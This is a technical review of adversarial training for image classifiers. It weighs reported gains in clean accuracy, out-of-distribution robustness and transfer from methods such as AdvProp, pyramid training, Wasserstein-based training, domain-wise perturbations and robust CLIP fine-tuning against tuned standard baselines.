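On LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene, clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. AdvProp reached 89.4%, so the generator had almost no advantage over it in clean accuracy. The generator's main benefit was resistance to kinds of attack not used in training. To test performance under distribution shift, a classifier was trained to tell cars from cats in LSUN images and then used on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 91.4% to 92.0%, about the same gain as on new LSUN images (94.2% to 94.7%).

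These are small gains on an easy two-class task. They were also measured against the original classifier, so the extra generated images may have helped even without an attack, as Mao and colleagues' reconstructions did.

### Stronger recipes, larger datasets and equal computation

*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested pyramid training and found that better ordinary augmentation removes most of its gain in clean accuracy. The tests used ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, with an improved training recipe. With only cropping and flipping, pyramid training raised clean accuracy from 72.9% to as much as 74.8%. With strong augmentation, it raised accuracy from 79.8% to 80.2% at best, and training with a one-step attack lowered accuracy slightly.

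They also developed a version that needs less computation because it learns one perturbation for the whole dataset. It updates this perturbation with gradients that training already computes, so it takes only about twice as much computation as standard training. The table compares the methods with strong augmentation. Results are in per cent, and training times are for eight A100 processors.

| Training | Hours | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
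|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.7 | 79.8 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 17.1 |
| Pyramid, one step | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.4 | 26.5 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Pyramid, five steps | 88.9 | 80.1 | 38.8 | 30.0 | 38.6 | 21.2 |
| One shared perturbation, budget 12/255 | 26.6 | 80.0 | 40.4 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 19.5 |

With the stronger recipe, the gains under distribution shift held up much better than the gain in clean accuracy. Five-step training still added 5 points on ImageNet-R, although it took seven times as long as standard training. Chiang and colleagues had no separate validation set, so tuning may explain part of the small differences in clean accuracy.

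Herrmann and colleagues report that longer standard training did not improve their ViT-B/16, so it is not an obvious alternative. A larger network or better augmentation might be a better use of the computation. An EfficientNet-B6 trained with AdvProp is 0.3 points more accurate than a standard B7 and needs about half the computation per image. Training it takes roughly 3.5 times as much computation, which could be worthwhile for a classifier that processes billions of images.

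Adversarial training can still help when the pretraining set is larger. Herrmann and colleagues pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet images. Using the pyramid attack during pretraining raised clean accuracy from 84.4% to 85.4% and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 51.3% to 56.2%. The gains on both measures were smaller for the strongest network that Mao and colleagues tested, a very large transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Discrete adversarial training raised its clean accuracy from 86.9% to 87.0% and its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 64.1% to 65.6%. Its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose more, from 26.4% to 32.8%.

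None of these experiments started from a network such as CLIP, which was pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. There seem to be few, if any, tests of AdvProp, pyramid training or discrete adversarial training with the recipes and datasets of 2025 and 2026. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on some OOD datasets, but this concerns adversarial training in general. It is therefore uncertain how much these accuracy-oriented versions would improve the best current classifiers.

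## Can adversarial training be designed for domains never seen in training?

Researchers have designed several forms of adversarial training for unseen domains, but on most benchmarks the gains over well-tuned standard training are no larger than the variation between runs. The theory behind these methods gives guarantees only for distributions close to the training data. Methods that allow larger or more realistic changes usually need extra information, such as labels showing which domain each training image came from, or examples of the expected shift.

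### The worst distribution within a given distance

Ordinary adversarial training alters each image separately. Distributionally robust optimisation instead lets an adversary choose a whole new distribution P, as long as it stays close to the training distribution P₀:

min over θ of [ max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ L(θ, x, y) ] ]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving images. The distributions within distance ρ of P₀ form a Wasserstein ball. The cost is often the squared ℓ2 length of the change to an image. Changing a label has infinite cost, so every image keeps its label.

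Suppose ρ = 1. The adversary can move every image by a distance of 1, or move 1% of the images by a distance of 10 and leave the rest unchanged, since 0.01 × 10² = 1. It can therefore concentrate on the images that are easiest to make the classifier get wrong.

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which each image has its own limit on how far it can move. It uses the W∞ distance, which measures the furthest any image moves instead of an average over all images. Every distribution within a W∞ distance of ε comes from moving each image by at most ε, so the worst one moves each image to the point within ε where the loss is highest. Training against that distribution is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training therefore already defends against distribution shift, but only against shifts that move no image further than ε.

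### Putting a price on distance

Finding the worst distribution in a ball of a given size is too hard for deep networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the limit ρ with a price γ for each unit of cost. The adversary then solves a separate problem for each image:

φ_γ(θ, x, y) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂² ]

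Training minimises the average of φ_γ. The adversary moves an image until going further would add more to the distance penalty than to the loss. If the loss rises with a constant slope g, the best move has length g/(2γ), so an image where the loss is ten times as steep moves ten times as far. FGSM would move both images by the full budget.

The two forms of the problem are linked by an exact equation:

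max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[L] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + E[φ_γ] )

A large penalty γ corresponds to a small ball. For any penalty, γρ + E[φ_γ] is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adding a term for the limited number of training images turns this bound into a certificate of robustness.

The adversary's problem also becomes easy when the penalty γ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, because the expression in square brackets then has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. This guarantee requires a loss that is smooth in the pixels, so it doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, because their outputs have kinks. With a smaller penalty, the method is a heuristic like PGD.

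Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate levels of robustness. Their main image experiment measured resistance to attacks on MNIST, not accuracy on an unseen domain. Their method matched or beat other adversarial training methods against small attacks but did worse against large ones.

### Measuring distance by features

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, kept the price but changed the distance. Adding colour to a grey digit changes many pixel values without changing what the digit is. They therefore measured the distance between the activations g(x) in the network's last hidden layer:

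c(x, x′) = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂²

The adversary can change the pixels freely as long as the network's features stay similar. The method needs only one training domain and no domain labels. In each round, it trains the network briefly, alters images by 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus a penalty for changing the network's features, and adds the results to the training set with their original labels. After K rounds, it trains on the enlarged set. This is not strictly adversarial training, because the altered images stay in the set and are not recomputed at every training step.

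Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other datasets. The best penalty depends on the unknown shift, so the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, across the 11 penalty values they tried with K = 4.

| Test digits | Standard training | Adversarial images added |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3 | 30.4 to 34.6 |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8 | 56.7 to 60.1 |
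| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6 | 41.8 to 45.0 |
| USPS (scanned handwritten digits) | 78.9 | 76.3 to 78.4 |

Results varied by roughly 1 to 3 points between runs, but every penalty value improved accuracy on the first three sets, so the gain is probably real. Preparing for distant domains slightly reduced accuracy on USPS, whose digits closely resemble those in MNIST.

A second experiment used computer-generated street scenes, in which the network labels every pixel. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over five conditions such as fog and winter. The method raised the score from 11.7% to 20.5% for a network trained on motorway scenes at night and tested on city scenes, but lowered it from 15.8% to 13.5% for one trained on spring city scenes and tested on motorway scenes.

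### A guarantee for ordinary adversarial training

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, proved a guarantee for any network that resists small attacks, however it was trained. Suppose that ℓ∞ changes of up to 2r to the training images alter the loss by at most η on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − q, the worst loss on any distribution within a W∞ distance of r differs from the training loss by at most

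η + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/q) ] / n )

Here M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of pixel values, n is the number of training images, and D is the largest ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between two possible images. The first term, η, measures robustness on the training images. The second accounts for the difference between those images and the full distribution. The limit does not depend on the network's size, which Yi and colleagues see as an advantage over earlier results.

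But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any existing image collection, because the second term is enormous for real images. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and D is close to that if images can range from nearly black to nearly white. With r = 8/255, the exponent is about 6.2 million, so the limit would be informative only if the number of training images had more than 23 million digits. Even with r = 1, the whole range of a pixel, that number would need more than 23,000 digits.

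Yi and colleagues also proved that adversarial training reaches the required robustness at a rate of about 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and that the network can reach an adversarial loss near zero. It also assumes that the loss curves downwards in every direction as the pixels change within the budget.

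That last assumption fails for the ResNet-34 in their experiments. The scores of a ReLU network are linear in the pixels within each small region, so the usual classification loss never curves downwards there. Sinha and colleagues got the downward curve from their penalty on distance, which ordinary adversarial training lacks.

In the experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images. At the harshest severity of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 71.0% with ℓ2 attacks and 73.8% with ℓ∞ attacks, although it fell on foggy and low-contrast images. On ImageNet-C, it rose from 15.0% to 36.3% with ℓ2 attacks and 33.4% with ℓ∞ attacks. However, 15.0% is unusually low for standard training, and Rusak and colleagues measured 39.2% for a standard ResNet-50, which is higher than both adversarially trained results on ImageNet-C. Better accuracy on corrupted images is also weak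 evidence of better accuracy on unseen domains such as sketches.

### Shifts that no usable ball contains

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not apply to distant distributions, such as the renditions in ImageNet-R. This limit affects any method based on a ball in pixel space. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. No classifier can then do better than guessing. Turning a photograph with a dark background into a pencil sketch on white paper changes many values by more than 0.5, so a ball large enough to contain the sketch also contains the grey square.

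A much smaller budget of 0.106 would let an attacker make two CIFAR-10 images from different classes identical, based on the smallest distance between classes that Yang and colleagues measured.

A ball based on average cost can contain a distribution in which a few images are sketches, but the ball must be very large to contain a distribution made up entirely of sketches. Measuring distance by features avoids some of these problems, since a photograph and a sketch of a dog could have similar features. But if a network already represents the two similarly, it has largely solved the problem of generalising to sketches. Otherwise, the sketch will still be far from the photograph in the network's feature space.

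### One change for a whole domain

Another approach restricts the adversary to changes that resemble a shift between domains. A universal perturbation is a single change added to every image. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used a separate one, δₑ, for each training domain e:

min over θ of Σₑ [ max over ‖δₑ‖ ≤ ε of Eₑ[ L(θ, x + δₑ, y) ] ]

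Eₑ is the average over the images in domain e, so the method needs domain labels. With only one training domain, it reduces to training with a universal perturbation.

For small ℓ2 budgets, ordinary adversarial training approximately adds a penalty of ε · E‖∇ₓL‖ to the standard loss, while the domain-wise version adds ε · ‖Eₑ[∇ₓL]‖ for each domain e. The domain-wise version averages the gradients before taking the length, so opposing gradients cancel and it penalises only sensitivity that the images in a domain share. For example, if a domain has two images with gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the ordinary penalty is ε and the domain-wise penalty is zero. If both gradients are (1, 0), both penalties are ε.

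Domain-wise adversarial training resembles invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. The practical version of invariant risk minimisation penalises how much each domain's average loss would change if all the network's outputs were scaled up or down. Xin and colleagues proved that this penalty is, apart from a constant term, the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty. The two match closely only when each domain contains one image and the perturbation is proportional to that image. The similarity is a reason to try domain-wise training, but it does not prove that such training learns invariant features.

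Xin and colleagues expect a change shared across a whole domain to target backgrounds. Photographs of cats on grass share a broad area of green, while each cat has its own outline, so a shared change affects the grass more consistently than the cats. They tested this by training on objects with backgrounds from the same class and testing on objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with standard training, at 72.6% compared with 71.9%.

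*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents two related methods that also need domain labels. The first, MAT, learns up to 20 perturbations for each domain and adds a weighted average of them to every image. This average is also a single perturbation within the budget, so MAT allows the same perturbations as the method of Xin and colleagues. Any difference in results must come from how training searches for the perturbation.

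The second method, LDAT, also limits the pattern of the change. For each colour channel, it multiplies a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one, which gives a low-rank perturbation. At 224 by 224 pixels and rank 10, this leaves 4,480 adjustable numbers per channel instead of 50,176. These perturbations represent bands and repeated blocks well but irregular outlines poorly. Wang and colleagues argue that backgrounds such as grass and snow have a similarly repetitive structure.

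Their theorem offers little support for either method. It gives a lower bound on how much a linear classifier relies on a spurious feature, and a condition under which this bound does not rise steadily with the strength of the correlation. The classifier could still rely heavily on the feature when the lower bound is small. The condition also requires a perturbation at least about four fifths as large as the spurious feature, although the theorem assumes the perturbation is much smaller than the feature.

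### Results against tuned standard training

Both groups used DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing methods under the same tuning procedure. The table gives Xin and colleagues' results in per cent, with the variation between runs. NICO has images of objects in varied contexts, and Colored MNIST has digits whose colour is a misleading clue.

| Training | PACS | Terra Incognita | NICO | Colored MNIST |
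|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 0.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 82.0 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.3 | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 57.9 ± 0.4 |
| Universal perturbation | 80.7 ± 0.4 | 41.9 ± 1.8 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 58.7 ± 2.3 |
| Method of Sinha and colleagues | 80.4 ± 0.0 | 26.1 ± 1.5 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 3.3 |
| Method of Volpi and colleagues | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 41.2 ± 0.7 | 69.5 ± 1.9 | 56.3 ± 0.4 |
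| Domain-wise perturbation | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 42.7 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 1.7 | 68.4 ± 2.0 |

On PACS, domain-wise adversarial training improved accuracy by 0.5 points over standard training, no more than ordinary adversarial training did. This gain is measured against a standard-training accuracy of 81.5%, which Xin and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark. Their own run of standard training gave 80.6 ± 0.6%, so the two baselines differ by 0.9 points, which is more than the reported gain.

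Accuracy changed more in individual styles than on average. Compared with the paper's own standard run, domain-wise training raised accuracy from 72.9% to 77.6% on sketches and from 74.2% to 77.6% on cartoons, but lowered it from 94.7% to 92.6% on photographs. This pattern fits other evidence that adversarial training reduces reliance on texture, though accuracy on sketches varied by about 2 points between standard runs.

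The gain of 9.9 points on Colored MNIST depends on tuning with labelled images from the test domain. When Xin and colleagues tuned on the training domains instead, domain-wise training scored 52.1% and standard training 52.0%. Someone with no data from the new domain could not get the 9.9-point gain.

Neither method based on Wasserstein distance beat standard training on any of the four tasks. The gains that Volpi and colleagues found on digits may depend on having a single, very uniform training domain. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on NICO, where it reached 66.6%, compared with 73.2% for standard training, although they used five ascent steps instead of 15.

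The next table shows the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, in per cent, with standard errors over three runs.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7 ± 0.3 | 62.1 ± 0.1 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 73.2 ± 1.9 | 28.1 ± 1.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 62.1 ± 0.3 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 29.1 ± 1.5 |
| MAT | 82.3 ± 0.5 | 64.5 ± 2.1 | 74.6 ± 0.8 | 74.2 ± 1.5 | 65.4 ± 8.1 |
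| LDAT | 82.6 ± 0.5 | 61.0 ± 0.9 | 75.3 ± 0.3 | 74.4 ± 1.6 | 52.5 ± 5.4 |

MAT averages 8.3 points more than standard training across the five datasets, but only about 1 point more without Colored MNIST, for which they too tuned on the test domain. On the other four datasets, none of the 12 differences between an adversarial method and standard training reaches two standard errors. Small real gains are possible, but three runs are too few to establish them.

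Tuning standard training matters more than most of these changes. On PACS, with one fixed group of settings, standard training scored 79.7% and MAT scored 82.3%, an apparent gain of 2.6 points. Tuning raised standard training to 81.7% and left MAT at 82.3%, which reduced the gain to 0.6 points.

These results for ordinary adversarial training are much better than those of Alhamoud and colleagues, who found a loss of about 5 points on PACS. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used much weaker attacks. Their ℓ2 budget on PACS was 0.1, while the ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 that Alhamoud and colleagues used allows a change with an ℓ2 length of about 3 at the usual image size. Very weak attacks avoid the loss, but training with them is close to standard training.

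Xin and colleagues also compared their method with others on six DomainBed datasets. Domain-wise training averaged 71.2% and standard training 70.9%. CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains and uses no adversarial examples, averaged 71.8%. When only one PACS style was available for training, domain-wise training scored 59.9 ± 2.4% and standard training 59.8 ± 1.6%.

### Learned models of snow and other changes

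If researchers know what kind of shift to expect, they can give the adversary realistic changes to choose from. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses a learned model of natural variation, G(x, δ), which takes an image x and returns the same scene under different conditions. For snow, changing δ can turn a light dusting into a blizzard. Training then minimises the loss under the worst setting within a chosen range Δ:

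min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

Ordinary adversarial training is the case where G(x, δ) = x + δ. A model of snow avoids the main weakness of a ball in pixel space because it can move an image a long way without turning it into a grey square or an object of another class, provided that the model keeps the object recognisable.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that this approach beats both standard training and norm-bounded adversarial training in tests that include traffic signs. Robey also studied whether a model of variation learned on one dataset can be reused on another. Reuse would help someone who has many snowy street scenes but few snowy photographs of the signs to be classified.

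A related method in the same thesis learns the changes from differences between the training domains, so it needs several of them but no images from the test domain. Robey applied it to tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images and PACS. It can work well if a new hospital differs from the known ones in the same ways that they differ from each other. The learned model may be unable to imitate a change that none of the training domains show, such as an unfamiliar stain.

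## Do adversarially trained features transfer better to new tasks?

Networks trained adversarially on ImageNet often transfer better to new tasks than standard networks do, especially when the new images are low-resolution or few of them are labelled. The advantage shrinks when the whole network is fine-tuned on the new task, and it has mostly not appeared in large pretrained models. Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, for example, lowers its average accuracy on new datasets. For ordinary image classification, there is no good evidence that adversarially trained features beat the strongest standard features available.

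### How transfer differs from OOD accuracy

In transfer, researchers refit the network to labelled images from the new task before testing it, which they don't do when testing OOD accuracy. Refitting can correct faults that would reduce OOD accuracy. For example, if a network relies on grass to recognise cows, a new final layer can learn to ignore the grass. The features only need to contain the information the new task requires, in a form the refitted layers can use.

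With fixed features, the researcher trains only a new final layer on the new task. With full fine-tuning, the researcher trains all the parameters, starting from their pretrained values. Fixed features show more clearly what the network learned in its original training, because full fine-tuning can replace features that don't suit the new task.

### Gains on twelve datasets

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained four architectures on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 two and four times as wide. They used standard training and adversarial training with nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, then transferred the networks to 12 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the best architecture and budget using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy using another. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

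| Dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, adversarial | Full fine-tuning, standard | Full fine-tuning, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
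| Birdsnap | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |

With fixed features, adversarial training never reduced accuracy. The average gain was 5.2 points, or 2.7 points without the two CIFAR datasets. With full fine-tuning, the average gain fell to 0.8 points, and the gains on Cars, Aircraft, Flowers and Pets disappeared. Networks that started from adversarially trained parameters were also better at locating and outlining objects.

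Part of the gain outside CIFAR probably has little to do with adversarial training. On Birdsnap, Flowers, Food and SUN397, the adversarially trained model that did best with fixed features was the widest network, trained with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of that length changes each colour value by less than 0.01 on the 0-to-255 scale. Yet training with this budget raised the widest network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%, while it changed the accuracy of the other three architectures by between −1.6 and 2.5 points, so the standard version of the widest network may have been a poor baseline.

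ResNet-50 does not have this problem. With the best of the nine budgets for each dataset, its average gain outside CIFAR was about 1.4 points, mostly from Aircraft, Cars, Caltech-101 and DTD. It still gained 15 and 21 points on the CIFAR datasets, so those gains do not depend on using the widest network.

### Robustness and source accuracy

The adversarially trained networks transferred well even though they were less accurate on ImageNet, where higher accuracy usually means better transfer. Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each improve transfer when the other stays the same, but that adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy.

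To test this, they trained six more architectures with a budget of 3 and fully fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy better among these networks (R² = 0.97) than among standard versions of the same architectures (R² = 0.79). The adversarially trained networks also did better on CIFAR-10 than standard networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. An adversarially trained DenseNet-161 with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10, while a standard MobileNet-v2 with 65.3% on ImageNet reached 95.9%. These two networks differ in architecture, but the adversarially trained DenseNet-161 also did better than the standard DenseNet-161, which reached 97.8%.

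On other datasets, the loss of ImageNet accuracy mattered more. With the same budget of 3, DenseNet-161's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.9% on Pets and from 97.9% to 95.8% on Flowers. Whether adversarial training helps therefore depends on the budget and the new task.

### Why the best budget differs

With fixed features, the best perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was about 3. For most other datasets it was at least ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues attribute this to how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel, which is 0 in one class and δ in the other. A standard network can learn to tell them apart however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore every change smaller than ε will treat them as the same if δ is less than ε. Recognising a breed of dog or a model of aircraft may depend on details nearly as small.

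ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers enlarge 32-by-32 CIFAR images before using them. Each original pixel then covers about 49 pixels, which makes the ℓ2 distance between any two images about seven times as large. An ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3 on the enlarged image is therefore equivalent to only about 0.43 on the original.

Salman and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 with fixed features. The adversarially trained version used a perturbation budget of 3.

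| Dataset | Original images, standard | Original images, adversarial | Shrunken images, standard | Shrunken images, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 | 79.6 | 94.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 56.6 | 78.9 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Food | 65.5 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 |
| DTD | 68.1 | 59.6 | 41.3 | 43.8 |

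On Pets, the same adversarially trained network scored 8 points lower than the standard one on the original photographs and 15 points higher on the shrunken ones. After shrinking, accuracy on all the datasets varied with the budget much as it did on CIFAR. Salman and colleagues regard this as support for their explanation, but not proof.

Much of the largest gain seems to come from low resolution rather than from new classes. Enlarging a small image makes it blurry, and adversarial training makes networks rely less on the fine detail that blurry images lack. The gain on CIFAR therefore resembles the gain on blurred and pixelated images in corruption tests. When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the shrunken images, the gain on Caltech-101 fell from 22 points to 4, and the gain on Pets became a loss of half a point. A standard network can evidently learn to handle blurry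 images if all its layers are trained on them.

Greater reliance on shape does not fully explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, with its painted textures, also makes networks rely more on shape, but those networks transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset that Salman and colleagues compared.

### When labels are scarce

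In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the number of labelled images from the new task. They retrained the last nine convolutional layers and the final layer of a ResNet-50, an approach between fixed features and full fine-tuning. The adversarially trained network was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and reached 57.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new tasks.

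| New task | 100 images, standard | 100 images, adversarial | 1,600 images, standard | 1,600 images, adversarial | All images, standard | All images, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 37.9 | 45.6 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5 | 37.9 | 62.1 | 77.8 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 34.3 | 51.8 | 74.1 | 85.0 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
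| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 66.1 | 71.8 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 68.7 | 83.8 | 94.5 | 97.1 | 99.2 | 99.4 |

The largest gain was 25 points, on SVHN with 400 labelled images. On both SVHN and KMNIST, the adversarially trained network did better with 1,600 images than the standard one did with 3,200, so it more than halved the labels needed. With all the labels, the gains were below one point, and on SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST a network trained from scratch beat both pretrained networks.

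SVHN and KMNIST are the least like ImageNet, and Utrera and colleagues conclude that robustness helps most with unfamiliar tasks. But the images in all six datasets are no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so their experiments do not separate the effect of unfamiliar content from that of low resolution. They also tested Caltech-101, which has larger photographs, but only after reducing the resolution or removing high frequencies. Adversarial training added 4.6 points in both cases. On the original Caltech-101 photographs, Salman and colleagues found that a model adversarially trained with the same budget reached 91.8% after full fine-tuning, compared with 93.4% for the standard ResNet-50.

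The attack itself contributes to the gain. Utrera and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet with random noise, limited to the same ℓ2 length of 3. It transferred better than the standard network, but much less well than the adversarially trained ones. Training with a one-step attack worked nearly as well as training with a 20-step attack, so the source network does not need the most computationally demanding form of adversarial training.

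After transfer to CIFAR-10 with 3,200 images, the training image that most influenced a prediction belonged to the same class as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the adversarially trained network and 55.1% for the standard one. The networks' accuracy differed by only about 5 points, so the adversarially trained network seems to group images of the same class more closely. This could help when each class has only a few labelled examples, and it fits the finding that adversarial training makes gradients easier to interpret.

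### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder ψ, which does the same for a caption. To classify an image without any labelled examples from the new task, a program embeds a caption such as "a photo of a cat" for each class. It then chooses the caption tₖ whose embedding points in the direction closest to that of the image:

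predicted class = the k with the largest cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) )

Zero-shot classification tests a model on a new task without refitting it. This makes it a harder test than ordinary transfer, where refitting can repair features that adversarial training has damaged.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial ImageNet images. The loss uses the cosine similarities between image and caption embeddings as class scores, and trains the encoder to match each adversarial image to the caption of its true class. This raised zero-shot accuracy under attack by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

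*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why TeCoA can harm CLIP's performance on unattacked images. TeCoA trains the encoder only against the captions of the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so that length can change arbitrarily. This matters when a larger model uses the embeddings directly to answer questions about images.

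Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new one to give an attacked image almost the same embedding as the original encoder gave the clean image:

min over φ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]

If FARE fine-tuning moves an image embedding of length 10 by a distance of 0.5, its cosine with any caption provably changes by at most 0.1 (2/10 × 0.5). A small FARE loss therefore keeps the scores for every possible class nearly unchanged, at least on images like those used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

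The table gives accuracy on unattacked images, in per cent. The average covers 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 datasets | Cars | Flowers | EuroSAT (satellite images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 62.6 |
| TeCoA, budget 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 51.8 | 26.1 |
| FARE, budget 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 25.4 |
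| TeCoA, budget 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 22.5 |
| FARE, budget 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 18.3 |

TeCoA doesn't appear to hurt performance on ImageNet, but only because it trained on the ImageNet labels. FARE preserves more of CLIP's general ability, but still loses an average of 6 points with the smaller budget and 12 with the larger one. In return, the encoders become more resistant to attack. Under attacks of 2/255, the original CLIP scored 0% on the 13 datasets, while FARE with a budget of 2/255 scored 43.1%.

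The same encoders do badly on photographs from new sources. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that FARE with a budget of 2/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 1 point on ImageNet, but by 15.5 points on ObjectNet and 30 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy did not change on sketches and fell by 2 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoders overfit to ImageNet, which is far less varied than CLIP's original training data. Their comparison had no encoder fine-tuned in the same way without attacks, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from ImageNet and how much from the attacks. The attacks must contribute something, because doubling FARE's attack budget, with the same images and method, lowered accuracy on ObjectNet from 53.4% to 43.9%.

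### Adversarial training from the start

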